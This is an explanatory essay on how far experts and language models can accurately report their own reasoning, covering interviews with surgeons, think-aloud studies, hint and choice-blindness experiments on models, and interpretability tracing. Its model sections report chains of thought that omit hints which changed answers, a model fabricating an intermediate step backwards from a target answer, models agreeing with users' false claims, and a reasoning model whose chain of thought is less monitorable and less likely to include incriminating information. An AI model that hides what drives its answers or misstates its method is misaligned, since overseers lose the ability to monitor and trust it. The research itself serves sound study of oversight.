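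Figures like these could arise even if nobody left anything out. Suppose three surgeons each close a wound in 12 steps, eight shared by all three and four unique to that surgeon, and each describes all 12. The combined list has 20 steps. All three surgeons share 40% of them, and each appears to omit 40%. The real surgeons probably did leave things out, but the percentages don't distinguish forgotten steps from differences in technique.

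A list of steps can also be too short. If every surgeon has practiced the same step until they no longer notice it, they may all fail to mention it in interviews, and the measured omission rate will be too low.

Lists of this kind describe a procedure in general, whereas a recording shows it performed on one patient. The colonoscopy list includes choosing between a heated and an unheated wire loop to remove a growth. A surgeon whose patient has no growths doesn't make that choice, so leaving it out doesn't make the report less complete. The list also includes obtaining the patient's consent, which a surgeon may think too obvious to mention.

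What surgeons say also depends on whom they are teaching. In *Utilization of a cognitive task analysis* (2012), a study of keyhole appendix removal, experts chose nine steps and six decisions as the main points to teach junior residents, but four steps and 13 decisions for senior residents. The residents watching the colonoscopies were beginners, so their teachers may have held back some decisions out of habit. Sullivan and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking the surgeons to be thorough and letting them add afterwards what they had left out.

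Sullivan and colleagues conclude that experts omit steps because they have "literally lost access" to them. But these same surgeons supplied the missing items when an interviewer reviewed the recordings and questioned them. As a group, then, they could still state the decisions, much as typists could place more letters when asked about one key at a time. Individual surgeons may still have been unable to state some decisions, because an item may have been listed if only one surgeon mentioned it.

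### Asking better questions

The interviews were a form of cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out which decisions, cues and knowledge a job requires. Besides asking for a description of the procedure, Campbell and colleagues asked when a surgeon should and should not perform the operation, what equipment it needs, which decisions come up, and what conditions favor each alternative. Cognitive task analysis takes 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise, according to Sullivan and colleagues.

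Such questions do produce fuller accounts. In the cricothyrotomy study, surgeons described 44% of the items on the list when they spoke without prompting at the start of the interview, and 66% after the interviewer's questions, which still left out about a third. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* describes this as 22% more steps than in unprompted teaching. The gain was 22 percentage points, or about 50% more steps, and the comparison was with the unprompted part of the interview, not teaching. Some of the gain may have come from having longer to talk, since the prompts always came second.

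A more complete account may not be more accurate. A surgeon who is asked how to tell that a patient isn't tolerating a colonoscopy may remember a sign they noticed or work out what a sign would be, and either answer makes the account more complete. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is*, looked for false statements as well as gaps. He had researchers with different amounts of experience design a simulated experiment and analyze its data, and found their explanations of how they had solved the problems "largely inaccurate". Inaccurate statements were more frequent where people used more abstract processes, such as building a mental model of the problem. But these processes are also the hardest for an observer to identify, so some of the disagreement may be due to errors in Feldon's own account of what people were doing.

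### The critical decision method

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method, a form of cognitive task analysis, while studying fire commanders for the US Army. Klein's *Critical Decision Method* describes it as an interview about an actual, non-routine event that called for expert decisions. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) presents it as a method for studying work done under time pressure in changing conditions, and as an extension of an older technique for collecting accounts of critical incidents.

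An interviewer might ask a fire commander about a particular night when the commander ordered a crew off a roof, rather than ask how commanders know that a roof is about to collapse. Interviewers may draw up a timeline of the incident, then go back over the decisions made during it. They ask what the commander noticed, how it differed from similar sights or sounds, and whether the situation seemed typical.

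A fire commander who is asked about one unusual event can search for a memory of it instead of relying on a general theory about roofs, and an unusual event is more likely to have held their attention. But the interview may take place long after the fire, when the commander knows how things turned out. The commander can then easily supply a cue that fits the outcome, whether or not they noticed it at the time.

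*Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* reports 41 cues, including signs of danger and features of the surroundings, from interviews with 30 experienced firefighters in the UK and Nigeria. The interviews alone can't establish which of these cues changed a commander's decision. That would require putting commanders through a simulated fire with and without a cue, and seeing whether they acted differently.

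### Whether trainees do better

Campbell and colleagues tested their cricothyrotomy list by randomly assigning 26 medical students and residents to two courses. Twelve took a course based on the list, and the other 14 took the usual course, which also included a step-by-step description, a demonstration and practice. Surgeons who didn't know which course each trainee had taken scored the trainees' operations on a model. The trainees taught from the list averaged 17.75 out of 19, and the others averaged 15.14.

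The 2.6-point difference is large for a short course, but some of it may come from how the researchers measured performance. The scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the course, and trainees on that course had practiced with an aid based on the checklist. Each course also had a different instructor, and the one who taught from the list had helped create it. The two groups did not differ significantly on a separate knowledge test.

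Other evidence favors such courses. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites an analysis of many studies in which training based on cognitive task analysis improved results by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would put the average trainee ahead of about 81% of people trained in other ways. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a review, describes five studies in which trainees' knowledge of a procedure improved significantly. These studies had no comparison group, so they don't show that trainees would have learned less from an ordinary course.

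Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, reports success outside surgery. She helped develop training for recognizing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The training drew on interviews about real cases, in which the interviewers collected the cues that clinicians use, such as signs of poor blood flow to the hands and feet. She writes that the training improved recognition of sepsis and patients' outcomes, though she is assessing a program she worked on.

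Better results for trainees are good evidence that the interviews collected useful knowledge, but weaker evidence that experts described their own thinking accurately. A resident can learn to recognize sepsis from a cue that an expert worked out during the interview and had never consciously used.

### Experts thinking aloud

Ericsson's approach was to record experts' thoughts as they worked. *Capturing Expert Thought with Protocol Analysis* (Ericsson, 2018) discusses concurrent reports from experts doing representative tasks, which reproduce the situations in which experts outperform other people, such as choosing a move in an unfamiliar chess position. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players, including grandmasters, think aloud in this way in research published in 1946. The chapter also cites studies of doctors interpreting heart tracings and of people playing snooker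 and poker.

Such tasks should produce fuller reports than routine ones because practice doesn't remove every intermediate thought. A strong player may recognize a promising move at once, but still has to work out what the opponent would do next and whether another move would be better. The player has to hold these possibilities in mind, so a think-aloud report may include plans, alternatives and judgments about each.

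In a chess study published in 2012, Moxley, Ericsson and two colleagues examined whether players choose better moves by thinking beyond the first one they mention. Players thought aloud about positions with a clear best move, and the researchers used chess software to score both the first move each player mentioned and the one they finally chose. The final choices were better on average, for experts as well as less skilled players and on easy problems as well as difficult ones.

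The players' final moves were better than their first ones, which suggests that they were deliberating and not just talking about a decision they had already made. The improvement doesn't prove that every alternative they mentioned affected the choice, and their reports don't explain how the first move came to mind. Thinking aloud for an experimenter may also have made some players deliberate longer than they would in a fast game.

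Arsal and colleagues' skilled golfers fit the same pattern, since they talked more about strategy than about the stroke. Ericsson's case is therefore strongest for planning and evaluation. It gives little reason to expect a surgeon to report how their hand guides a camera around a bend in the bowel.

### Different tasks and different questions

Part of the conflict comes from comparing routine work with difficult cases. A colorectal surgeon has done many colonoscopies, while a chess player facing a new position can't simply remember the answer. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that their surgeons might have recalled more if the procedure had been harder or the patient's anatomy unusual.

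But repetition doesn't explain all the omissions. Campbell and colleagues note that even expert surgeons seldom perform a cricothyrotomy, yet the surgeons teaching it omitted slightly more of the decisions and explained far fewer of the steps than those teaching a colonoscopy. If surgeons mainly omitted what they have done too often to notice, they should have described the cricothyrotomy more fully. The comparison is rough because the lists differ, and surgeons have plenty of practice at parts of the operation, such as making incisions. Still, it suggests that the way surgeons teach, or the way researchers score their teaching, accounts for some of the omissions.

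It also matters whether an expert is describing a general procedure or a single occasion. Beilock and Carr's putting study suggests that a full general account is poor evidence that an expert remembers the last performance. The filmed surgeons' accounts fell in between, because each surgeon was treating one patient while teaching a procedure that the resident would later have to perform on others. The critical decision method and Ericsson's tasks both keep the expert to a single case, which makes their statements easier to check.

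Finally, the researchers asked for different things. The surgeons were told to "think out loud", but also to describe their steps and decisions thoroughly. That requires selecting and explaining, which Ericsson and Simon place in Level 3, so the surgeons' omissions are not evidence that plain thinking aloud fails. A grandmaster who thought aloud about a position for ten minutes would also do badly on a test like the surgeons', omitting most of a list of what a beginner needs to know, such as how a knight moves or why players usually castle early.

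Asking experts for reasons can instead lead them to report too many. The family doctors already named more risk factors than had measurably influenced their decisions, so asking them to be thorough might lengthen the list without showing which factors they used.

Interviews and think-aloud studies can be combined. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, include protocol analysis, the study of people's spoken thoughts, in the critical decision method. An expert could first think aloud during a difficult case without explaining anything, then go through a recording with an interviewer. A trainer could use everything the expert said, but a researcher studying how the expert reached the decision would need to keep the two sets of statements apart, because only the first was free of the interviewer's questions.

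## Language models: stated reasons compared with behavior

A researcher who doubts a language model's account of a decision can have the model make the decision again with one detail changed and no memory of the first time, which isn't possible with a surgeon. This may take only seconds. Researchers have therefore been able to give models versions of the experiments on hidden causes, swapped choices and fitted weights.

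A model's explanation of an answer it has already given resembles a retrospective report, and its chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, but neither comparison is exact. The model generates the explanation from the text so far, including its own answer, and an observer who read the same text could often write a similar explanation.

Ericsson and Simon argue that people who think aloud only voice thoughts they would have had in silence. By contrast, removing a language model's chain of thought can change its answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and reworded them to see whether the answers changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect varied substantially from task to task, so a model may need its chain of thought for one question and give the same answer without it on another.

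Developers often train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, by rewarding correct final answers. This favors text that helps the model reach a correct answer, even if the text omits some of what influenced that answer. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of plausible explanations, so they can produce the kind of reasons that Nisbett and Wilson say a culture supplies ready-made.

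### Hints that go unmentioned

Turpin and colleagues ran the hidden-cause experiment on language models in 2023. They gave prompts features that favored a particular answer, such as a suggestion attributed to an expert, or worked examples in which the right answer's position followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

This works like the detergent experiment but avoids one of its weaknesses, which was that nobody could tell which students would have answered "Tide" without learning "ocean-moon". A researcher can ask a model the same question with and without the hint, and score only the cases where the answer changed. Some answers may still change by chance, because models usually choose their words partly at random, but researchers can reduce this randomness or measure how often it changes the answer.

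Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. They put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggested answer and information the model was not supposed to have. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When Chen and colleagues used a training method that led models to exploit hints more often, the models acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

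In a single-author preprint, released before peer review, Young used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognize a hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler explanation may be that a final answer is usually a short summary of the reasoning. A keyword search may also count passages that mention a hint but dismiss it.

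No single percentage can describe how faithful a model is, because the result depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment and on the type of hint. In an earlier paper, Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

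The newest measurements, reported in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), cover eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The paper compares simple hints with complex ones that a model must work out before using them. It measures how often a model follows a hint without disclosing it, minus how often it picks the same option when there is no hint. For example, if a model picks option C 10% of the time without a hint, and follows a hint toward C without disclosing it 35% of the time, the difference is 25 points.

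All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without disclosing them. With complex hints, undisclosed use fell to near the level expected without a hint for most of the models. Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always disclosed them.

Simple and complex hints may differ in the way that recognizing a face differs from doing a long multiplication in Ericsson and Simon's theory. A simple hint might change a model's answer without leaving any trace in the text, but a model may have to write down the steps to work out a complex one. If so, a chain of thought is more informative about influences that take many steps to work out, but it is still poor evidence that no simple cue affected the answer.

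The results for the newest models also depend on how much of their reasoning researchers can see. Several developers release only a summary of the chain of thought, so a hint missing from the summary may have appeared in the original. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8's verbalized reasoning reflects its later behavior well, but Anthropic is assessing its own model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information.

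### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

Hint experiments mainly test what a chain of thought leaves out. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, another single-author preprint, Jeripity Venkata (2026) examines the reasons a chain of thought states. He gave eight models factual questions along with documents that contradicted the correct answers. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions.

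The reasoning behind opposite answers was nearly as similar as the reasoning behind matching ones. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, average similarity was 0.784 for opposite answers and 0.817 for matching ones, compared with 0.140 for unrelated questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled both times that Tsutomu Seki was a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar. It then followed a document calling him a politician in one answer and rejected the document in the other.

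The recited facts clearly don't determine which answer a model gives. But Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. The model had to choose between the document and its own knowledge, so these phrases may have been the most relevant part of its explanation. Even without them, GPT-4o's reasoning showed a statistically reliable change when its answer changed, but the other models' reasoning did not.

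### Swapped choices

Developers often train models on people's judgments about which of two AI responses is better. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), also a single-author preprint, used such judgments to repeat the choice blindness experiment, first with people and then with models.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses. In four of each person's comparisons, the page asking for their reasons showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it. They objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and Wu counted the other 91% as undetected. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, they praised its "specific and accurate information".

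But Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person's written reasons said that the wrong response was on the page. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of those who had never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. Some reasons also fitted the response people had originally chosen. As in the face experiments, the figure for undetected swaps probably includes some that people noticed but didn't mention. Wu argues that this distinction doesn't matter to a company collecting training data, which receives no objection either way. It does affect what the experiment shows about people's knowledge of their own choices.

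Wu had fifteen language models each choose between two responses and give reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models each went along with this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials.

The models' original choices and reasons were still in the text, so a model could correct the mistake by comparing its earlier reply with the new message. Wu then repeated the test with the earlier reply cut to a bare label, such as "B". Four of the fifteen models went along with the false statement significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected nearly every mistake, and one went along with the false statement less often than before.

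Wu concludes that some models were matching text rather than monitoring themselves. This is plausible, since the label alone should have revealed the mistake. But a model may go along with a user even after detecting the contradiction. In a separate condition, a user correctly identified the model's choice and then urged it to reconsider, and the 13 models that Wu tested properly gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. Some apparent choice blindness could therefore be the same tendency to agree with users. Correcting the mistake isn't evidence of introspective access, because anyone with the transcript could do it.

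### Explaining a random choice

A model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and a separate procedure usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, used this random step to study explanations of choices that were decided only by chance. The paper, also a single-author preprint, covers two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

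Shkolnikov told the models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have settled on option 7 in one run and option 3 in another. When the model was later asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten.

Once a randomly drawn answer was in the text, the model's later preference followed it in about 99% of cases, and its explanations followed it too. When Shkolnikov instead supplied a secret choice and a reason at the start, the models recovered that reason.

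A model might truthfully explain why it was more likely to pick 7 than 3. It could not give a true reason why one run produced 7 and another produced 3, because the runs differed only in the random draw. This is harder to establish with people, who may have had a reason and forgotten it. But the result applies to arbitrary choices, and doesn't show that models invent their explanations of a long calculation in the same way.

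### Stated reasons and fitted weights

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted attribute weights to language models' choices, as Morris and colleagues did for people choosing homes. The models chose between two imaginary drugs, public policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all four. After each choice, the model named the attribute that had mattered most.

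The researchers used a formula much like the one for the renter. They multiplied each attribute's fitted weight by the difference between the two options, measured in steps from low to high. With weights of 1.5 for efficacy and 1.2 for safety, a drug that is one step better than the other on efficacy and two steps better on safety gets 1.5 from efficacy and 2.4 from safety. Safety then counts as the main driver of the choice, despite its smaller weight.

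Four families of models, each in two versions, made the choices. The formula correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices that researchers had not used to fit it. The attribute a model named matched the formula's main driver 61.0% of the time. When the researchers included an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, models almost never named it.

The formula's errors account for part of the mismatch. Its main driver always favors the option it predicts, so when that prediction is wrong, a stated reason favoring the model's actual choice can't match the driver. Mismatches were also more common when the two largest contributions were similar. For this comparison, the researchers identified the main driver from the model's actual choice. The named attribute differed from that driver in 42.0% of the cases where the two largest contributions were closest and 11.0% of those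 where they were furthest apart.

However, 61% isn't a high score for an observer either. If the researchers drew the levels at random, the chosen option was usually better on only one or two attributes. Someone who saw the choice and picked one of these attributes without knowing the model's weights would then match the formula roughly half the time. An observer who knew which attributes most people care about might do better. Freedman and Toni did not include an observer control, so the 61% can't show that the models used any private knowledge.

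In 314 cases, the attribute a model named differed from the fitted one. Removing the information about the fitted attribute changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. The fitted weights were therefore usually a better guide to what affected the choice, but many of the attributes the models named also had some effect.

Three of the four model families named the matching attribute more often when they reasoned before choosing. In the fourth, Ministral, the match was worse, but its reasoning version was a separately trained model whose choices the formula also predicted less well. Reasoning first may help a model explain its choice more accurately, but it may also lead the model to choose in a way that is easier to explain.

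Models have done better when researchers tested them on decision weights introduced by training. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different factors, then asked them to report those weights. The models did so accurately, and further training improved their reports. Random weights make a good test because a model can't infer them from common ideas about what matters in a decision.

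As Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Plunkett and colleagues allow that the reports might draw on stored self-knowledge rather than observation of a decision as it happens. Morris and colleagues' results leave the same possibility open for people. Freedman and Toni asked about individual choices, and answering those questions might require different knowledge. A model could know its general policy and still name the wrong attribute for a particular decision, much as expert golfers could explain putting in general but remembered less about their last putt.

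### What would count as introspection

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behavior and compared it with an observer, a second model that had equivalent information about that behavior. The first model predicted itself better than the second did. This meets Nisbett and Wilson's requirement that self-reports be more accurate than observers' guesses.

But a model can predict its answer by working out what the answer would be. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have simulated itself in this way. Similarly, a person asked how they would solve 17 × 6 can solve it and describe the result. Their prediction may be more accurate than an observer's because they have the same habits each time, even if they know nothing else about those habits.

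In 2025, Song and colleagues proposed a different standard, which requires a model's report to be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that uses no more computation. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with unlimited resources could run a copy of the model and record what it does. They showed that some apparent successes do not meet this standard.

Singh and colleagues agree that a report must depend on information inside the model that the input alone doesn't reveal, which they call privileged access. But a model also uses its internal activations to judge whether a film review is positive, and nobody takes this as evidence that it is introspecting. They therefore also require the model to represent something about its own states, such as that it reached an answer by guessing, which they call second-order computation.

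Experiments by Singh and colleagues show how a model can seem to have privileged access to its own activations when it doesn't. Other researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model, and found that the model could often label new sentences correctly after seeing labeled examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only a basic numerical encoding of the words, before the model had processed them in context. The classifiers did as well as the model or better. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that they no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

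The table compares what each group looked for.

| Researchers | Evidence sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Predicting its own behavior better than another model with equivalent information | Achieved after training |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Accurate reports of randomly generated decision weights | Achieved, and improved by training |
| Song and colleagues | Greater reliability than any outside method that costs no more computation | Some apparent successes fail |
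| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access and second-order computation | Existing evidence judged insufficient |

These results can all be correct, because the groups set different standards. Binder's and Plunkett's results support the view that a model can, within limits, give accurate information about itself that an outsider would struggle to get. They are weaker evidence that a model monitors its own calculations as they happen, and accurate reports alone might never establish this. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could produce such reports by responding directly to an internal state, without the model representing that state as its own. They conclude that researchers will also need evidence about how the model's internal computation is organized.

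## Language models: explanations compared with internal computation

Changing a prompt can show that a hint influenced a model's answer, but researchers have to examine the model's activations to learn what it computed along the way. They can then check whether the steps in the model's explanation took place, which was seldom possible with typists or surgeons.

### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model reaches the right answer, 95, by two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other finds only the last digit, matching a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 with a total ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the answer without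 carrying.

When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. One of the routes the researchers traced did depend on the digits 6 and 9, but nothing in those routes matched the carried 1. The researchers found the same routes when they traced the answer within the conversation that included this question, so the model hadn't switched to the school method there.

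Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through adjustments that make its answers more accurate, so the two skills can develop separately.

The case resembles a compiled skill, but there is no evidence that this model once added by carrying and later stopped. It is closer to the case of the ball players who could catch but explained catching as a spectator might, since anyone who had learned arithmetic at school could have written the model's explanation. Forgetting is also a less likely explanation than it would be for a person, because a model can draw on activations from earlier in a conversation. Some trace of the original calculation was probably still available when the model described its method.

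### What the tracing method can miss

Lindsey and colleagues couldn't read the routes directly from the model, because each of its artificial neurons typically takes part in many unrelated tasks. They trained a second program, called a replacement model, to imitate the original using 30 million components called features. Few features are active at once, and each often responds to something a person can recognize. To learn what the arithmetic features respond to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then worked backwards from the answer, recording which features had affected which others, and dropped the weaker connections.

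These traces are hypotheses about the original model, so the researchers tested some of them by changing that model's activations. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no explicit sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model has to predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps the original model find last digits.

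It is harder to show that the trace contains everything that mattered. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the researchers can't interpret the difference. They also took as given the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one place in the text to another. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's researchers publish their work, acknowledges that these traces omit attention's computations. Some form of arithmetic carrying could have gone unnoticed in attention or in the uninterpreted difference, though the model could find the answer without it.

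The tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases where it had worked. The addition case therefore shows that a model can misdescribe its method, but it doesn't show how often models do so.

Another of their cases shows how an explanation could be true but incomplete. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". Features for Texas contributed to this answer, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had explained its answer by saying that Dallas is in Texas, it would have named a step it used but left out the direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which skipped Texas.

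A model's written steps can also look like a calculation but be false. In one chain of thought, the researchers found that the model had started from a target answer and worked backwards to make up an intermediate value that would lead to it. The text presented the value first and then the answer.

### Finding what a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the activations that a model is ready to put into words, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model processes each fragment of text in a series of stages called layers. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers, *h*, and the version at the last layer determines what it writes next. The researchers' method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in this list at one layer alters the final version, at the same place in the text or later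 on. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

Here ∂ stands for a small change, and *J* is a table of numbers that converts a change at one layer into its average effect at the end of the model. Multiplying an activation by *J* and applying the model's own last step gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model produce. Averaging across many texts gives better evidence of a general tendency to produce a word, because an activation might favor the word in one sentence for reasons peculiar to that sentence.

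The list often includes words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list at successively later layers. The first two are intermediate results of the kind people mention when they think aloud.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether these activations control what a model reports. They asked the model to think of a sport and name it. When they swapped the activation for soccer with the one for rugby, the model named rugby instead.

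They also split the model's full representation of each concept into a J-space part, which combines a few of the word patterns found by the lens, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the representation's variance. But when the researchers adjusted both parts to the same strength, swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when they prevented the change from spreading into the J-space.

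Gurnee and colleagues recognize that this result is partly built into their method, because they chose the J-space for its effect on words. Their results on reasoning are more surprising. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" although the word appeared nowhere in the text. Swapping spider for ant in the model's internal representation changed the answer to "6". In 90 questions of this kind, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken step changed the answer to match in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest of its representation did so in 28%. When the researchers swapped the rest but held the J-space part fixed, the rate fell from 28% to 6%. The model therefore seems to use the same small part of the representation both to name a concept and to reason with it.

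### Skills that bypass the reportable part

A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage where the next word should be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave "unacceptable", but the lens didn't show the label "adjective" anywhere in the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, the label appeared at three places in the same passage. The model used the grammar correctly both times.

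The table shows two larger tests of this difference. In one, the researchers swapped Spanish for French in the J-space while the model handled a Spanish passage. In the other, they changed line lengths in the forties to lengths in the sixties.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
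| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| State the line length in characters | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text with matching line breaks | Breaks in about the right place | No change |

Placing line breaks resembles a practiced human skill. The model must track the length of each line, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did so. They appeared when the researchers asked for the length, much as golfers remembered more about their strokes when an odd putter made them pay attention. A correct answer of 46 would still be a content report and wouldn't show that the model knew how it had placed the line breaks.

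The language test also shows that a word in the lens may have no influence on what the model is doing. "Spanish" appeared about as often when the model was continuing the passage as when it was naming the language, but changing it affected only the naming task.

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the model could do without the J-space by suppressing its ten most active words at each point in the text, except for words the model was about to say. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a text was positive and find an answer in a passage. It did much worse at translation, summaries, simple codes and questions that required linking two facts, scoring well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model left intact.

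Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the others as flexible, but they admit that they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. Multiple-choice knowledge questions survived, while performance fell on trivia questions without options and on translation, which a fluent bilingual person may do with little effort. The researchers suggest that a task might count as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space. The finding that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition. Ericsson and Simon's levels of verbalization carry the same risk of circularity.

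### How far the human comparison goes

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, which inspired this work. According to the theory, people become conscious of information when it enters a shared system that many otherwise separate brain processes can use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They have a stake in the result because they were commenting on a test of their own theory, after a long exchange with the researchers.

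They cite Ericsson and Simon for the view that people can genuinely introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step thinking. They suggest that the J-space has similar limits, mentioning choice blindness and the addition case, but concede that this isn't yet well documented. The addition trace came from Claude 3.5 Haiku and most of the lens results from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the two studies together don't show that the addition routes lie outside the J-space.

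Dehaene and Naccache also point out differences between the human brain and the model. The brain can sustain a thought through repeated loops of activity, while a model passes each fragment of text through its layers once and can continue for longer only by producing text. The J-space can hold about 25 active words, far more than human working memory, but many of those words belong to a single idea. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of unrelated words, it held only about six at a time across all the relevant layers combined.

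### Training that removes the written steps

Suppressing the J-space hurt a model's performance on math problems less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the written text held intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have held. Training can move the intermediate steps back inside the model by teaching it to give the same answers without writing them out, a method known as internalized or implicit chain of thought.

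Developers can train a model in stages to answer without written working. They first train it on problems with full working, such as "ten sixes are 60, seven sixes are 42, 102" for 17 × 6. They then delete the first step from the examples and continue training until the model is accurate without it. They repeat this with each remaining step until only the question and the answer are left. According to Gurnee and colleagues, earlier work on implicit chain of thought established that training on written reasoning can affect how a model computes its answers even after the text is removed.

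This is closer to human practice than the addition case, because we know the model used to write the steps. It could also provide the evidence missing for most human skills. Researchers could save a copy of the model after each stage, ask every copy how it got 102, and look for 60 and 42 in its activations. If they still found the numbers, they could change 42 to 36 and see whether the answer became 96. If it did, "I added 60 and 42" would be a true report of a step the model no longer writes. If the numbers had disappeared because the model had memorized the answer, the same explanation would describe a method it no longer uses.

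Both parts of this test could mislead. A model trained to give bare answers may get worse at explaining anything because it has lost the habit, and this could be mistaken for lost access to its steps. The lens is also less dependable for numbers. In a test covering countries, months, animals and number words, swaps of number words worked poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or in a form the lens doesn't pick up. The lens might therefore fail to show 60 even if the model still used that step.

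### Reporting a concept that researchers inserted

Researchers can test a model's reports about its thoughts by inserting a thought themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models. To obtain the activation pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations while the model was asked about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might insert a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

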